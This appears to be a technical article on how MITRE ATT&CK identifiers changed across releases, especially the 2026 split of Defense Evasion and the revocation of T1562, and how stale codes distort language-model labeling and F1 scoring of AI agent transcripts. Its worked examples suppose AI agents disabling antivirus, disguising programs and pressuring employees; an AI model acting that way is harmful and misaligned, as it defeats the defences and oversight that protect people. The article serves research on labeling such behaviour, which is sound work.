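MITRE wrote new entries for the two tactics. One entry, Active Scanning (T1595), covers probing a victim's systems over the network to gather information before breaking in. MITRE's v8 changelog lists these entries as version 1.0, and many of their definitions begin with "Before compromising a victim". With v8, a labeler could use Enterprise alone to label the early part of an AI agent's transcript, when the agent was still examining its target from outside. Labeling that part with v7 required PRE-ATT&CK.

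Old PRE-ATT&CK labels are harder to convert than most labels from v6, because MITRE replaced each old definition with a notice that points only to the new matrix as a whole, without naming a specific replacement. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the catalogue for a threat-sharing platform. In its record of the change, one entry's old text describes attackers who use a mobile app developer's account or signing keys to publish malicious updates, and the new version contains only the general notice.

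The notice therefore helps only someone who already knows what the old code meant. Anyone else has to find the definition in data from before v8 and then look for a suitable Enterprise entry.

### Old identifiers still in public use

MITRE updated its own examples in 2020 but could not update what others had published. Red Canary decided not to convert its earlier articles and reports, and warned readers to expect a mixture of old and new labels for some time. The older articles stayed online unchanged while new work gradually adopted sub-techniques.

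Old codes also still appear in reference works and software. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures, has a page called *Remote Desktop Protocol* that uses the code T1076, which MITRE replaced with T1021.001 in v7. A public copy of Atomic Red Team also has a page of remote desktop tests titled *T1076*. Anyone who takes labels from that copy will get the old code, even if they downloaded it recently.

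This material is still useful, and MITRE has kept the v6 data so that readers can look up what an old code meant. But much of the public text that people read, search tools index and language models are trained on still gives T1086 as the code for PowerShell.

T1059 and T1105 need the most care because they are still valid but covered something different in v6. Readers can safely assume the older meaning in a report from before March 2020. The date is weaker evidence for later work, because an author may have copied labels from an older source or used outdated tools.

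## The 2026 split of the Defense Evasion tactic

In v19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic (TA0005), the goal of getting past a victim's defences unnoticed, into Stealth, which kept the code TA0005, and Defense Impairment, which received the new code TA0112. TA0005 therefore changed meaning, as the technique codes T1059 and T1105 had in 2020. In the same release, MITRE revoked 17 Enterprise entries and gave the ICS domain its first sub-techniques.

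### Why MITRE divided the tactic

Suppose one AI agent renames its program to look like part of Windows, and another switches off the antivirus software. A labeler using v18 would put both actions under Defense Evasion. With v19, the first falls under Stealth, because the defences still work but miss the program, and the second falls under Defense Impairment, because the defences have stopped working. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as techniques that "degrade, disable, or undermine" security controls and monitoring by directly interfering with them.

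MITRE explained its reasons in a March blog post by Allison Henao and Alice Koeninger, and Amy Robertson described the final details in an April post. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a summary by a company that sells alert investigation software, calls Defense Evasion the "most bloated tactic" in the catalogue. It also argues that the two kinds of behaviour need different responses, because analysts have to look for more evidence when an attacker may be hiding, but have to contain the damage at once and check that the control works again when an attacker has disabled one. D3 Security suspects that MITRE also wanted to expose that many security teams would not notice if their monitoring went silent.

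MITRE had announced the plan six months earlier. MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), the programme of its October conference, lists a talk by Cat Self on new Enterprise tactics. At that time MITRE planned to call the second tactic Impair Defenses, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*. But Impair Defenses was already the name of a technique, T1562, and in v19 MITRE uses the name for neither a tactic nor a technique. In an article from late 2025, the name may refer to the planned tactic, while in a transcript labeled at the same time it refers to the technique.

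### Techniques that kept their codes

Most Defense Evasion techniques kept their codes and changed only their tactic. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, which compares v18.0 with v19.0, shows the change in the `kill_chain_phases` field. The value changed from `defense-evasion` to `stealth` for Rootkit and to `defense-impairment` for Modify Cloud Resource Hierarchy.

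MITRE also raised the major version number of these entries, even where the definition stayed the same. Rootkit, for example, went from 1.3 to 2.0.

MITRE lists 18 techniques under Defense Impairment. Six have new codes, T1685 to T1690, and the other 12 kept their v18 codes. A labeler can't always tell a technique's tactic from its definition. For example, MITRE lists Delete Cloud Instance under Defense Impairment, although it covers attackers who delete a virtual machine "to evade detection and remove evidence of their presence", which sounds like hiding.

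A few techniques from Defense Evasion are in neither of the two new tactics. D3 Security reports that they now belong to tactics such as Lateral Movement, Privilege Escalation and Execution.

### The successors of Impair Defenses

T1562 covered changes to a victim's systems that hinder or disable their defences, as MITRE's *Impair Defenses* describes. In v18 it had 12 sub-techniques, numbered .001 to .013 with no .005. MITRE revoked T1562 and all its sub-techniques in v19 and named a successor for each.

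| Code in v18 | Name in v18 | Successor in v19 |
|---|---|---|
| T1562 | Impair Defenses | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools |
| T1562.001 | Disable or Modify Tools | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools |
| T1562.002 | Disable Windows Event Logging | T1685.001, Disable or Modify Windows Event Log |
| T1562.003 | Impair Command History Logging | T1690, Prevent Command History Logging |
| T1562.004 | Disable or Modify System Firewall | T1686, Disable or Modify System Firewall |
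| T1562.006 | Indicator Blocking | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools |
| T1562.007 | Disable or Modify Cloud Firewall | T1686.001, Cloud Firewall |
| T1562.008 | Disable or Modify Cloud Logs | T1685.002, Disable or Modify Cloud Log |
| T1562.009 | Safe Mode Boot | T1688, Safe Mode Boot |
| T1562.010 | Downgrade Attack | T1689, Downgrade Attack |
| T1562.011 | Spoof Security Alerting | T1685.003, Modify or Spoof Tool UI |
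| T1562.012 | Disable or Modify Linux Audit System | T1685.004, Disable or Modify Linux Audit System Log |
| T1562.013 | Disable or Modify Network Device Firewall | T1686.002, Network Device Firewall |

Three old entries map to T1685, including T1562.001, which covered stopping or altering security software, and T1562.006, which covered keeping that software's data from reaching the people who monitor it. After conversion, the labels no longer distinguish an agent that stopped a security program from one that left it running but diverted its reports.

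Labels shortened to the old parent technique, T1562, can convert to the wrong new technique. Suppose an agent restarts a computer in safe mode, in which Windows runs without most security software. The full v18 label, T1562.009, converts correctly to T1688. But if a study shortened the label to T1562 before publishing it, the `revoked-by` link leads to T1685, Disable or Modify Tools. Shortened labels for firewall changes and downgrade attacks have the same problem. Researchers should therefore convert the full label before shortening it.

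The split also affects technique counts. The 13 old entries all belonged to one technique, while their successors belong to five (T1685, T1686, T1688, T1689 and T1690). An agent that disabled a security tool, changed a firewall, restarted in safe mode, forced a downgrade and turned off command history would count as using one technique under v18 and five under v19.

Some successors also differ in scope from the entries they replaced. Spoof Security Alerting covered false messages from security tools, including false reports that a tool was still running. Its successor covers only false user interfaces, such as a fake Windows Security window. If an agent sent a false status report to a central server without changing anything on a screen, the automatic conversion would give that action a label that doesn't fit.

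Firewall labels may also need review because MITRE added T1686.003, a sub-technique for the Windows firewall that has no predecessor. The old T1562.004 included Windows, so its labels convert to T1686, which is valid but less specific. D3 Security advises users to find the Windows cases and relabel them as T1686.003.

In v18, MITRE's firewall entry T1562.004 included a mention of changes to a computer's network settings that indirectly affect its firewall. MITRE moved that mention in v19 to T1686.002, which is the successor of a different firewall entry, T1562.013. A program that follows the link from T1562.004 arrives at T1686, and the link doesn't show that some of the old entry's text moved elsewhere.

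T1685 also took in two sub-techniques from Indicator Removal (T1070). Clear Windows Event Logs (T1070.001) became T1685.005, and Clear Linux or Mac System Logs (T1070.002) became T1685.006. T1070 is still valid but no longer includes them. A study that reports only techniques, not sub-techniques, therefore counts an agent that wipes a Windows event log under Indicator Removal with v18 and under Disable or Modify Tools with v19.

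In total, MITRE revoked 14 Enterprise sub-techniques and added 14, which is why their number stayed at 475.

### What a lookup catches and what it misses

A program can easily find out-of-date T1562 labels, because the v19 data marks the code as revoked. The successor code may still need review.

The program should follow the `revoked-by` link before it reads the tactic. In the v19 data, all 17 revoked Enterprise entries have `stealth` as their tactic, probably because MITRE replaced the old tactic's name throughout, but 15 of them have successors under Defense Impairment. A program that looked up T1562.001 without following the link would label switching off antivirus software as Stealth.

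TA0005 is harder to deal with because the code isn't revoked or deprecated, and searching for it still returns a current tactic. If a transcript shows an agent disguising a program and disabling a security tool, both actions count towards TA0005 under v18. Under v19, only the disguise does, and disabling the tool counts towards TA0112. Someone comparing the two totals for TA0005 would conclude that the agent had evaded defences half as often, although both totals describe the same transcript.

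An outdated label is easier to spot if it includes the tactic's name and not just its code. Looking up "Defense Evasion" or the data value `defense-evasion` in the v19 Enterprise data will fail, and someone will notice, but looking up TA0005 will still succeed. D3 Security warns that alert rules and reports that refer to TA0005 will keep working but match a narrower set of behaviours.

Other labels in the same file can help date it. A file that contains TA0112 must date from v19 or later, and T1562 points to v18 or earlier. If neither appears, the file could date from before or after the split, because the agent may not have interfered with any defences.

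If each label includes both the technique and the tactic, a program can check whether v19 lists that technique under TA0005. This finds techniques that MITRE moved entirely to Defense Impairment, but not those it lists under both new tactics.

T1211 is still a valid technique, but its old labels have a similar problem. MITRE renamed it from Exploitation for Defense Evasion to Exploitation for Stealth, and created Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) for attackers who exploit a software flaw to weaken a victim's defences. An old T1211 label could now belong under either code. D3 Security recommends deciding case by case whether the attacker wanted to hide or to break something.

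### Why old totals can't be divided automatically

MITRE lists some techniques under both Stealth and Defense Impairment. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, explains that the split follows the attacker's intent, which is not always clear from the technique alone.

Suppose a study from 2025 counted 30 actions under Defense Evasion and recorded the technique for each. After someone updates the technique codes, the invented totals look like this:

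| Where v19 lists the technique | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stealth only | 15 |
| Defense Impairment only | 8 |
| Both | 5 |
| Neither | 2 |

The correct total for Stealth could be from 15 to 20, and for Defense Impairment from 8 to 13. A program that counts the five ambiguous actions under both tactics will report 20 and 13, which add up to 33 even though only 28 actions belong to the two tactics. Dividing the five evenly would be a guess, so someone has to reread the transcripts to find out what the agent was trying to do each time.

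If the study published only the total of 30, readers cannot work out even these ranges. This applies to any Defense Evasion figure based on v18, including those that Guru and colleagues calculated from accounts Anthropic banned.

Adding Stealth and Defense Impairment together doesn't exactly reproduce the old Defense Evasion count either. Even if an analyst counts each ambiguous action only once, the sum omits the two actions whose techniques moved elsewhere. To compare old and new results fairly, the analyst needs the technique labels and has to assign all of them to tactics from the same release.

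### Social Engineering

MITRE also created a technique called Social Engineering (T1684) in v19. It covers attackers who persuade people to give them access, approve a change, reveal information or run something harmful. They can do this by email, by phone, on a collaboration platform or through a help desk.

Two older Defense Evasion techniques became sub-techniques of T1684. Impersonation went from T1656 to T1684.001, and Email Spoofing went from T1672 to T1684.002. MITRE kept the wording of Impersonation and rewrote parts of Email Spoofing, mainly to explain how email systems check a sender's identity. A script can convert the labels for both with little risk. A study that reports techniques but not sub-techniques will count one where it used to count two, the opposite of what happened to T1562.

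The new parent technique, T1684, is broader than the two entries it absorbed, Impersonation and Email Spoofing. If an agent pressures an employee into approving a payment without pretending to be anyone else, a labeler using v19 can choose T1684. Neither of the two v18 entries fits that behavior, so there may be no old label to convert.

Social Engineering (T1684) also overlaps with Phishing, which MITRE kept as a separate technique. MITRE writes that Social Engineering "may include" common patterns such as phishing. Two labelers who both use v19 could therefore give the same deceptive email different codes. A labeling guide would need a rule for whether to use Phishing, Social Engineering or both.

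Elsewhere in Enterprise, v19 added techniques for attackers' use of public AI services and for generating content.

### Sub-techniques for industrial systems

MITRE split Defense Evasion only in Enterprise. For Mobile, MITRE's *April 2026 Mobile Updates* (2026) lists one technique change in v19, a minor update to Phishing (T1660). ICS has its own tactic called Evasion, which MITRE kept.

The main change to ICS was the addition of sub-techniques. The nine revoked techniques now belong to new parent techniques, whose codes appear in MITRE's *April 2026 ICS Updates* (2026).

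| Technique in v18 | New parent in v19 | Sub-technique in v19 |
|---|---|---|
| Block Command Message | Block Operational Technology Message (T1691) | Command Message |
| Block Reporting Message | Block Operational Technology Message (T1691) | Reporting Message |
| Unauthorized Command Message | Unauthorized Message (T1692) | Command Message |
| Spoof Reporting Message | Unauthorized Message (T1692) | Reporting Message |
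| System Firmware | Modify Firmware (T1693) | System Firmware |
| Module Firmware | Modify Firmware (T1693) | Module Firmware |
| Default Credentials | Insecure Credentials (T1694) | Default Credentials |
| Hardcoded Credentials | Insecure Credentials (T1694) | Hardcoded Credentials |
| Block Serial COM | Block Communications (T1695) | Serial COM |

The new sub-technique name "Reporting Message" can mean either that an attacker stopped a machine's status report from arriving or that the attacker sent a false one. "Command Message" is ambiguous in the same way. A label that gives only the sub-technique's name loses this distinction, so it also needs the code or the parent technique's name.

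MITRE added 18 ICS sub-techniques, and the other nine have no predecessor. Two of them, for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, are listed with Serial COM under Block Communications. The remaining seven belong to three techniques that kept their codes. For example, Remote System Discovery (T0846) now has sub-techniques for port scans, broadcast discovery and multicast discovery. An old T0846 label is still correct, but a labeler using v19 could choose a more specific one.

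### Changes since v19

MITRE's v19.1 release in May patched many ICS entries, including all five new parent techniques and all 18 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *May 2026 ICS Updates* (2026). The August release, v19.2, patched six Enterprise techniques, none of which was a successor of T1562 or a Social Engineering entry. It changed no ICS techniques, according to MITRE's *August 2026 ICS Updates* (2026).

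MITRE kept the same number of Enterprise tactics in v20 and listed no revoked or deprecated Enterprise techniques, so a T1562 label converted to v19 still has a valid code in v20. MITRE did edit some definitions, and its *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) gives 11 September as the date of the latest change to T1685.

MITRE deprecated some ICS techniques in v20 and added others, and the number of sub-techniques rose from 18 to 26. ICS labels updated in May therefore need another check and may need another update.

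## Why language-model labelers give out-of-date identifiers, and how to hold them to one release

Suppose an AI agent switches off a computer's antivirus software, and someone asks a language model to label the transcript. In v20, the right label is T1685, Disable or Modify Tools. A model that learned about ATT&CK from text written before April 2026 will probably identify the behaviour correctly but give it an out-of-date label, T1562.001, which was the code for this behaviour until v19.

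An out-of-date identifier can come from the model's training, the prompt, reference material that the labeling software looks up, or the list that the software uses to check answers.

### Four possible outcomes

A label can be wrong in several ways, and each needs a different fix. The table shows the possible outcomes for the antivirus example in a study that uses v20.

| Outcome | Example | Reason |
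|---|---|---|
| Current and correct | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | v20 lists the code, and its definition fits. |
| Out of date | T1562.001, Disable or Modify Tools | MITRE revoked the code in v19. |
| Never existed | T9999 | No release has contained it. |
| Valid but wrong | T1686, Disable or Modify System Firewall | v20 lists the code, but the agent didn't touch a firewall. |

A program can recognise most out-of-date codes by the withdrawal marks in the v20 data. Before counting a code as invented, it should also look for the code in other releases, the 2020 beta and the other two domains. For example, T1685 is a real code but is too new for a study that uses v18.

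A lookup can't tell whether a valid code fits the action, so someone has to compare the code's definition with the transcript. Some of the mismatches also come from old releases. For example, a model that labels a copy between two office computers as T1105 may have learned the definition from before 2020. Because T1105 is still a valid code, counting only out-of-date codes misses such errors and understates the effect of old releases.

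### Where an old release can enter

A language model learns ATT&CK codes from its training text, which ends at a cut-off date. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, for example, so its training could not have included a code that MITRE created in 2026. The model can't work the code out either, because nothing about disabling security software suggests the number 1685.

A later training cut-off doesn't fully solve the problem, because T1562.001 was the correct code for almost six years, and texts that use it will probably outnumber those that use T1685 for some time.

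Definitions also go out of date. *ThreatPilot* (2024) reports that MITRE had modified 81.5% of techniques since 2022, so its researchers had two experienced analysts recheck the existing labels on eight reports against the latest descriptions. Many of the modifications were probably minor, such as new examples.

Labeling prompts often contain worked examples, which can go out of date when ATT&CK changes. An example that pairs "kills security tools" with T1562.001 can lead even a recently trained model to give the old code. The labeler may also copy old codes from the transcript. For example, an agent that runs tests from an old copy of Atomic Red Team may leave T1076 in its file paths.

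Some labeling systems also use retrieval, which searches a stored copy of ATT&CK for entries that resemble the action and adds the closest ones to the prompt. If the stored copy is v18, the prompt will include T1562.001 with its full definition and no sign that MITRE has since revoked it.

Retrieved entries can strongly influence a model's answer, even when they don't fit the passage. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models passages from threat reports and asked which ATT&CK techniques each passage described. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.83 without retrieval and 0.74 with a simple search of the reference material. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong techniques or misses right ones. The paper explains that wrongly retrieved entries became wrong answers.

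A trained classifier can choose only from a fixed list of labels, so one with a v18 list can never output T1685, which is not in v18. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classifiers and fine-tuned language models need repeated maintenance as MITRE adds and revises techniques. But a classifier's labels all come from one release, which makes them easier to translate than the mixture a language model may produce.

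Adding new techniques to a classifier requires examples with reliable labels. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes a classifier that suggests techniques on the pages of CIRCL's public vulnerability database, where the suggestions are marked as unverified. The classifier improved steadily as the researchers added examples labeled by experts, but adding examples labeled by a language model either made no difference or made it worse. For one vulnerability, Create Account, a correct technique with only five expert-labeled training examples, dropped from 18th to 32nd in the classifier's ranking after the model-labeled examples were added. Techniques from a new release will also have few expert-labeled examples at first, so a team may not be able to update its classifier quickly by having a language model label more.

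If the software checks codes against an old validity list, it can accept outdated codes and reject current ones. In a system that otherwise uses v20, a v18 list accepts T1562.001 and rejects T1685, even when T1685 is the model's correct answer.

### What studies have measured

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) tested how a small language model handles unfamiliar codes. The researchers trained it on a dictionary of 622 technique codes from v20.0, with three kinds of question about each code, each worded three ways. The training data also included 338 conversations about security advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

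The researchers kept 50 other codes out of the dictionary, and the model never named any of them correctly. Twenty of these codes appeared in the advisory conversations, but mostly in bare lists. Even when the prompt included the correct ATT&CK entry, at most 2 of 50 answers used it correctly. About 80% followed the pattern of the advisory answers and were filled largely with codes that were common there.

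Large and small models trained before a release are equally unfamiliar with its new codes. Larger models are much better at using reference text, so they would probably gain more from seeing the correct entry, but they may still tend to output codes that were common in their training data.

In an example from *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a model labeled a behaviour "T1556.004: Bypass User Account Control", but T1556.004 is Modify Authentication Process: Network Device Authentication. A program that checked only that the code exists would accept this label.

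Giving a model the valid codes doesn't ensure that it chooses the right one. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. Two of the researchers had labeled the sentences by hand. Every prompt listed all 211 Enterprise techniques from v17.1 to prevent invented answers, but the best F1 score was only 0.22. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

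Valid but wrong labels are often close to the right answer. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) compared wrong labels for three attacks with the most similar correct techniques. The wrong and correct techniques shared at least one tactic in 6 of 15 cases for SolarWinds, 13 of 26 for XZ Utils and 19 of 24 for Log4j. Judging from these small samples, a reviewer who only skims the labels could easily miss such errors.

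No one seems to have published how many of the ATT&CK codes that models give are out of date. Accuracy scores don't show this, because they count old, invented, and valid but wrong codes alike as errors. If the gold labels are equally old, the scores count old codes as correct.

The gold labels that Ryan and colleagues wrote under v17.1 give a rough idea of how common out-of-date codes could be. Impair Defenses made up 2.9% of their 2,028 labels, or about 59, and MITRE revoked that technique in v19. A model that reproduced the gold labels perfectly would therefore give a code that is out of date in v20 at least 2.9% of the time.

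### A test of the out-of-date share

A direct test would give several models the same actions and sort each answer into the four outcomes. The actions should include some whose codes changed at known dates and some whose codes did not, such as these:

| Action | Older code | Code in v20 | Changed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a PowerShell script | T1086 | T1059.001 | v7, July 2020 |
| Switching off antivirus software | T1562.001 | T1685 | v19, April 2026 |
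| Pretending to be a colleague | T1656 | T1684.001 | v19, April 2026 |
| Looking up network settings | T1016 | T1016 | No change |

Some of the models should have cut-off dates before April 2026 and others well after it. Ideally they would all come from one developer, to limit other differences. Each model should label the actions once from memory and once with the v20 definitions in the prompt. The researchers should record the answers before any software corrects them. Experts should then judge the valid codes without knowing which model gave them.

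If models with early cut-offs give T1562.001 and later ones give T1685, the cut-off date is probably the main cause. If the later models also give T1562.001, the amount of older text in their training data is a more likely cause. PowerShell is a useful comparison, because current models could be trained on years of reports that use T1059.001. The experts should also note when a valid but wrong label would have been right under an older definition, as with T1105.

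### CTIFoundry and its saved copy of ATT&CK

*CTIFoundry* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns threat reports and four public security catalogues, including ATT&CK, into a database for AI agents to search. The system splits 321 reports into 688 passages. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, then lists the attacker's behaviours in each passage, quoting the phrase that describes each behaviour and giving it a technique code. A program looks up every code in a saved copy of ATT&CK before adding it to the database.

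The researchers report that the finished database contains no "fabricated identifiers", by which they mean that every identifier occurs in the source data. A label can meet that standard and still be out of date or wrong.

The paper appeared in August 2026, four months after v19, but its labeling prompt fits an earlier release. The prompt refers to 14 tactics, the number in Enterprise from v8 to v18. It also gives codes for seven example behaviours. Six of these codes are still valid in v20, but T1562.001, given for disabling security tools, is not.

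The prompt's age doesn't show which release the saved copy is. Cheng and colleagues call the copy a pinned snapshot, but their account of the build includes no release number. They took the copy unchanged from CTIConnect, and neither the CTIConnect paper nor its project page includes one.

The copy probably predates v19. The first version of the benchmark, *CTIArena* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), dates from 13 October 2025, 15 days before v18 came out. If the copy is as old as that version, it is from v17 or earlier. But the benchmark grew from 691 questions on the project page to 1,860 in the later paper, so the researchers may have updated the copy too.

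The number of sub-techniques also suggests an older release. CTIFoundry's database has 518 links between sub-techniques and their parents, while ATT&CK had 522 sub-techniques across all three domains in v18 and 540 in v19. That count is closer to v18 but doesn't match either release.

The copy contains 1,076 ATT&CK entries, which is more than the 839 techniques and sub-techniques that *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) counted in v15.1, or the 935 in v20. The copy may include withdrawn entries, or its total may count techniques with several tactics more than once. If it includes withdrawn entries, a program that only checks whether a code is present will accept revoked codes.

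Without knowing the release, we can't say whether the check would catch T1562.001. The possibilities are as follows:

| Saved copy | What the check does with T1562.001 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| v18 or earlier | Accepts it | The label is valid for that release but out of date for anyone using v19 or v20. |
| v19 or later, with withdrawn entries that the check doesn't exclude | Accepts it | An out-of-date label enters the database as valid. |
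| v19 or later, with current entries only | Rejects it | The database loses the label unless the software corrects it. |

The researchers also tested how accurately six models chose techniques. They took passages in which the original report had named a technique code and removed the code before the model saw the text. They added about 40 phrases that should get no label. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.749, so about a quarter of the labels it gave were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a precision of 0.551.

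The researchers say smaller models mostly miss behaviours rather than invent them, but in these figures the smaller models also gave more wrong labels. Some apparent errors may come from the gold labels, since the original reports could have used codes from different ATT&CK releases.

### Holding every step to one release

To pin the version, the team should choose a release, save its data file, and record the full release number, such as v20.1. MITRE updates its public data repositories with each new release, so software that always downloads the newest file could change releases in the middle of a study.

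The definitions, the retrieval index, the classifier's label list and the validity list should all come from this file. People usually write the prompt's examples by hand, but a program can search the prompt for codes and check them against the same file. If the file is from v19 or later, this check would flag the T1562.001 example in CTIFoundry's prompt.

The labeling model needs the chosen release's definitions before it picks a label. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, adding the ATT&CK taxonomy to the prompt raised how often one model's first five answers included the correct technique from 49.20% to 56.27%. Another model improved by only 2.96 percentage points.

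The v20 Enterprise domain has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so including every full definition would make the prompt very long. Retrieval can shorten it but may select unsuitable entries. When She et al. used retrieval to label a report about the njRAT worm, they got 12 wrong labels, compared with 3 from a direct prompt. One remedy is to divide the text into single behaviours and search for each separately. In *CTIConnect*, Cheng et al. found that dividing the text this way raised precision from 34.2% to 71.8%.

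Giving a model the definitions only after it has chosen its candidate techniques isn't enough to hold it to one release. In *CTI2TTP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a model proposes five techniques for each behaviour and then compares each one with its official definition. They write that supporting a new ATT&CK release requires only updating the definitions. But their published prompt for proposing techniques asks for valid codes without listing any, so the model has to recall them. GPT-4o, the main model in their tests, could not recall T1685, and the comparison step can't add a technique the model didn't propose.

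The software can also limit the model to codes in the chosen release. The simplest way is to list them in the prompt, as Ryan and colleagues did, but the model may still give other codes. A stricter method blocks any code not on the list while the model is writing its answer. In both cases, the list should contain only current entries from the right domain, plus an option for "no suitable entry".

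A program should look up the complete code the model gives, including any sub-technique digits, and check whether MITRE has withdrawn it. It should also check that the name matches the code. This would catch the T1556.004 error in *CyberThreat-Eval*, and it can reveal an older release. For example, a model that calls T1070 "Indicator Removal on Host" is using the name from before v12.

A second request to a model can check whether the definition fits the evidence. When Cheng and colleagues removed this step from CTI2TTP, precision on 150 reports fell from 82.15% to 55.55%. In one case, the system proposed Proxy for an attacker who used false network addresses, but the check rejected the label because the report didn't describe traffic passing through an intermediary.

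The check also rejected 24 correct labels. The full system cost about 23 cents per report with GPT-4o, compared with about 1 cent for a single prompt with an instruction to reason step by step.

The right way to handle a failed code depends on why it failed. If the code is out of date and has a named successor, the software can translate it, and a person can then review the result. An invented code has no successor, so the software should ask the model again, supplying the relevant definitions and limiting the number of attempts. If no attempt produces a suitable label, a person should review the action.

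Dropping every failed label is easier but can distort the results. In a v20 study, it would remove all T1562 labels, so agents would appear to interfere with defences less often than they did. Researchers should therefore report how many labels they retried, translated and dropped.

### When a valid answer hides an error

Forcing a model to choose a valid code can make its errors harder to find. In a v20 study, a simple lookup will catch the old code T1562.001. If the software allows only v20 codes, the model might correctly choose T1685, or it might choose the firewall technique T1686, which is wrong but passes the lookup. Only someone who reads the transcript will notice that error. The old code would have been more useful, because its `revoked-by` link leads to T1685.

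We don't know how often this happens. Ryan and colleagues got poor results with a list of valid codes in every prompt, but had no comparison without it, so we can't tell whether the list caused any of the errors. Researchers could find out by running the same models with and without the restriction and counting how many out-of-date answers become correct and how many become valid but wrong.

In the meantime, a labeling system can keep the benefits of restriction without losing the original answer. The model first answers freely and quotes the part of the transcript that supports its label. It then chooses from the permitted list, and the software saves both answers. A record for the antivirus example might look like this:

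| Field | Saved information |
|---|---|
| ATT&CK release | v20.1 |
| Quoted evidence | The log line that shows the antivirus service stopping |
| First answer | T1562.001, Disable or Modify Tools |
| Result of the check | Revoked in v19 |
| Correction | Second attempt with the v20.1 definitions |
| Final answer | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools |

A program should confirm that the quotation appears word for word in the transcript. CTIFoundry similarly checks the text it extracts from reports. An exact quotation lets a reviewer judge the label without searching through thousands of lines, though it doesn't prove that the label is right. Reviewers can start with records whose first and final answers differ. They should also check a sample of records whose answers match, because a model can give the same valid but wrong code twice.

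## How mixed versions lower accuracy and agreement scores

Scoring programs usually compare a labeler's identifiers with the gold labels as plain text, so they count T1562.001 and T1685 as different labels, although both can mean that an agent disabled a security tool. A labeler who understood every action in a transcript can therefore get a low score just for using an older ATT&CK release than the experts did.

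### Precision, recall and F1

For each transcript, the labeler produces one set of identifiers and the experts produce another. Three standard measures compare the two sets:

- Precision = correct labels ÷ labels given
- Recall = correct labels ÷ gold labels
- F1 = 2 × correct labels ÷ (labels given + gold labels)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. A false positive is a label that the labeler gave but the experts did not, and a miss is a gold label that the labeler did not give.

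If a labeler writes the out-of-date identifier T1562.001 and the gold label is T1685, the old code counts as a false positive and the new code as a false negative. This lowers the labeler's score as much as misreading the action completely would.

### Five actions under three releases

Suppose an AI agent carries out five actions in a test, and three people label the transcript, one using v6, one v18 and one v20. All three understand every action. The v20 labels are also the gold labels.

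| Action | v6 | v18 | v20 (gold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a PowerShell script | T1086 | T1059.001 | T1059.001 |
| Creates a Windows service | T1050 | T1543.003 | T1543.003 |
| Disables a security tool | T1089 | T1562.001 | T1685 |
| Scans for network services | T1046 | T1046 | T1046 |
| Copies a tool from one computer to another | T1105 | T1570 | T1570 |

The v6 labeler matches the gold labels only on the network scan, for an F1 of 2 × 1 ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.2. The v18 labeler matches them on everything except the security tool, for an F1 of 0.8. The expected code for the security tool is T1685, which nobody could have given before MITRE created it on 14 April 2026.

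A check for withdrawn codes would explain three of the v6 labeler's four errors but not T1105, whose meaning changed in v7.

The score also depends on how the software handles a code it doesn't recognise. The table shows the results for the v18 labels if the software keeps T1562.001, drops it, or keeps it and adds T1685.

| Treatment of the v18 labels | Correct | Given | Precision | Recall | F1 |
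|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep T1562.001 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Drop T1562.001 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Keep T1562.001 and add T1685 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Dropping the old code raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.89 and precision to 1.00, but the labels no longer show that the agent disabled a security tool.

Having both codes gives a slightly higher score still. In the CTIFoundry paper, Cheng and colleagues write that an extra identifier lowers the score exactly as much as a miss, but this is only approximately true of F1. Here, the score is 0.91 with one extra label and 0.89 with one miss.

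Both codes can also end up in one set when researchers pool labels. *Beyond Single Reports* combines the techniques each method found in all the reports about an attack campaign, then scores the combined set. If a method labelled the same behaviour T1562.001 in one report and T1685 in another, the combined set would contain that behaviour twice.

The F1 is also 0.8 if the gold labels come from v18 and the labeler uses v20, so the labeler loses marks for using the newer version. This could happen to recent models on any benchmark whose gold labels predate April 2026.

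### Why scoring only parent techniques doesn't help

Many studies ignore sub-techniques when they calculate scores. Before scoring answers in their CTIConnect benchmark, Cheng and colleagues remove differences in capitalisation and prefix from the identifiers and drop the sub-technique suffix, so T1059.001 matches T1059. In the CTI2TTP system, Cheng and colleagues tell the model to recommend only techniques, not sub-techniques.

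Sparse data is a good reason to shorten labels to their parent techniques. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for every label because its data had too few examples of most sub-techniques. In one test set, 34.7% of the sub-techniques appeared only once, so a single answer could decide the whole score for each of them.

Removing the sub-technique suffixes from the labels doesn't raise F1 in the five-action example. The v20 gold labels become T1059, T1543, T1685, T1046 and T1570. The v18 labels become the same set with T1562 in place of T1685, so their F1 stays at 0.8. The v6 labels have no suffixes to remove, so their F1 stays at 0.2. In each mismatch, MITRE had moved the behaviour to a different parent technique or made it a technique of its own.

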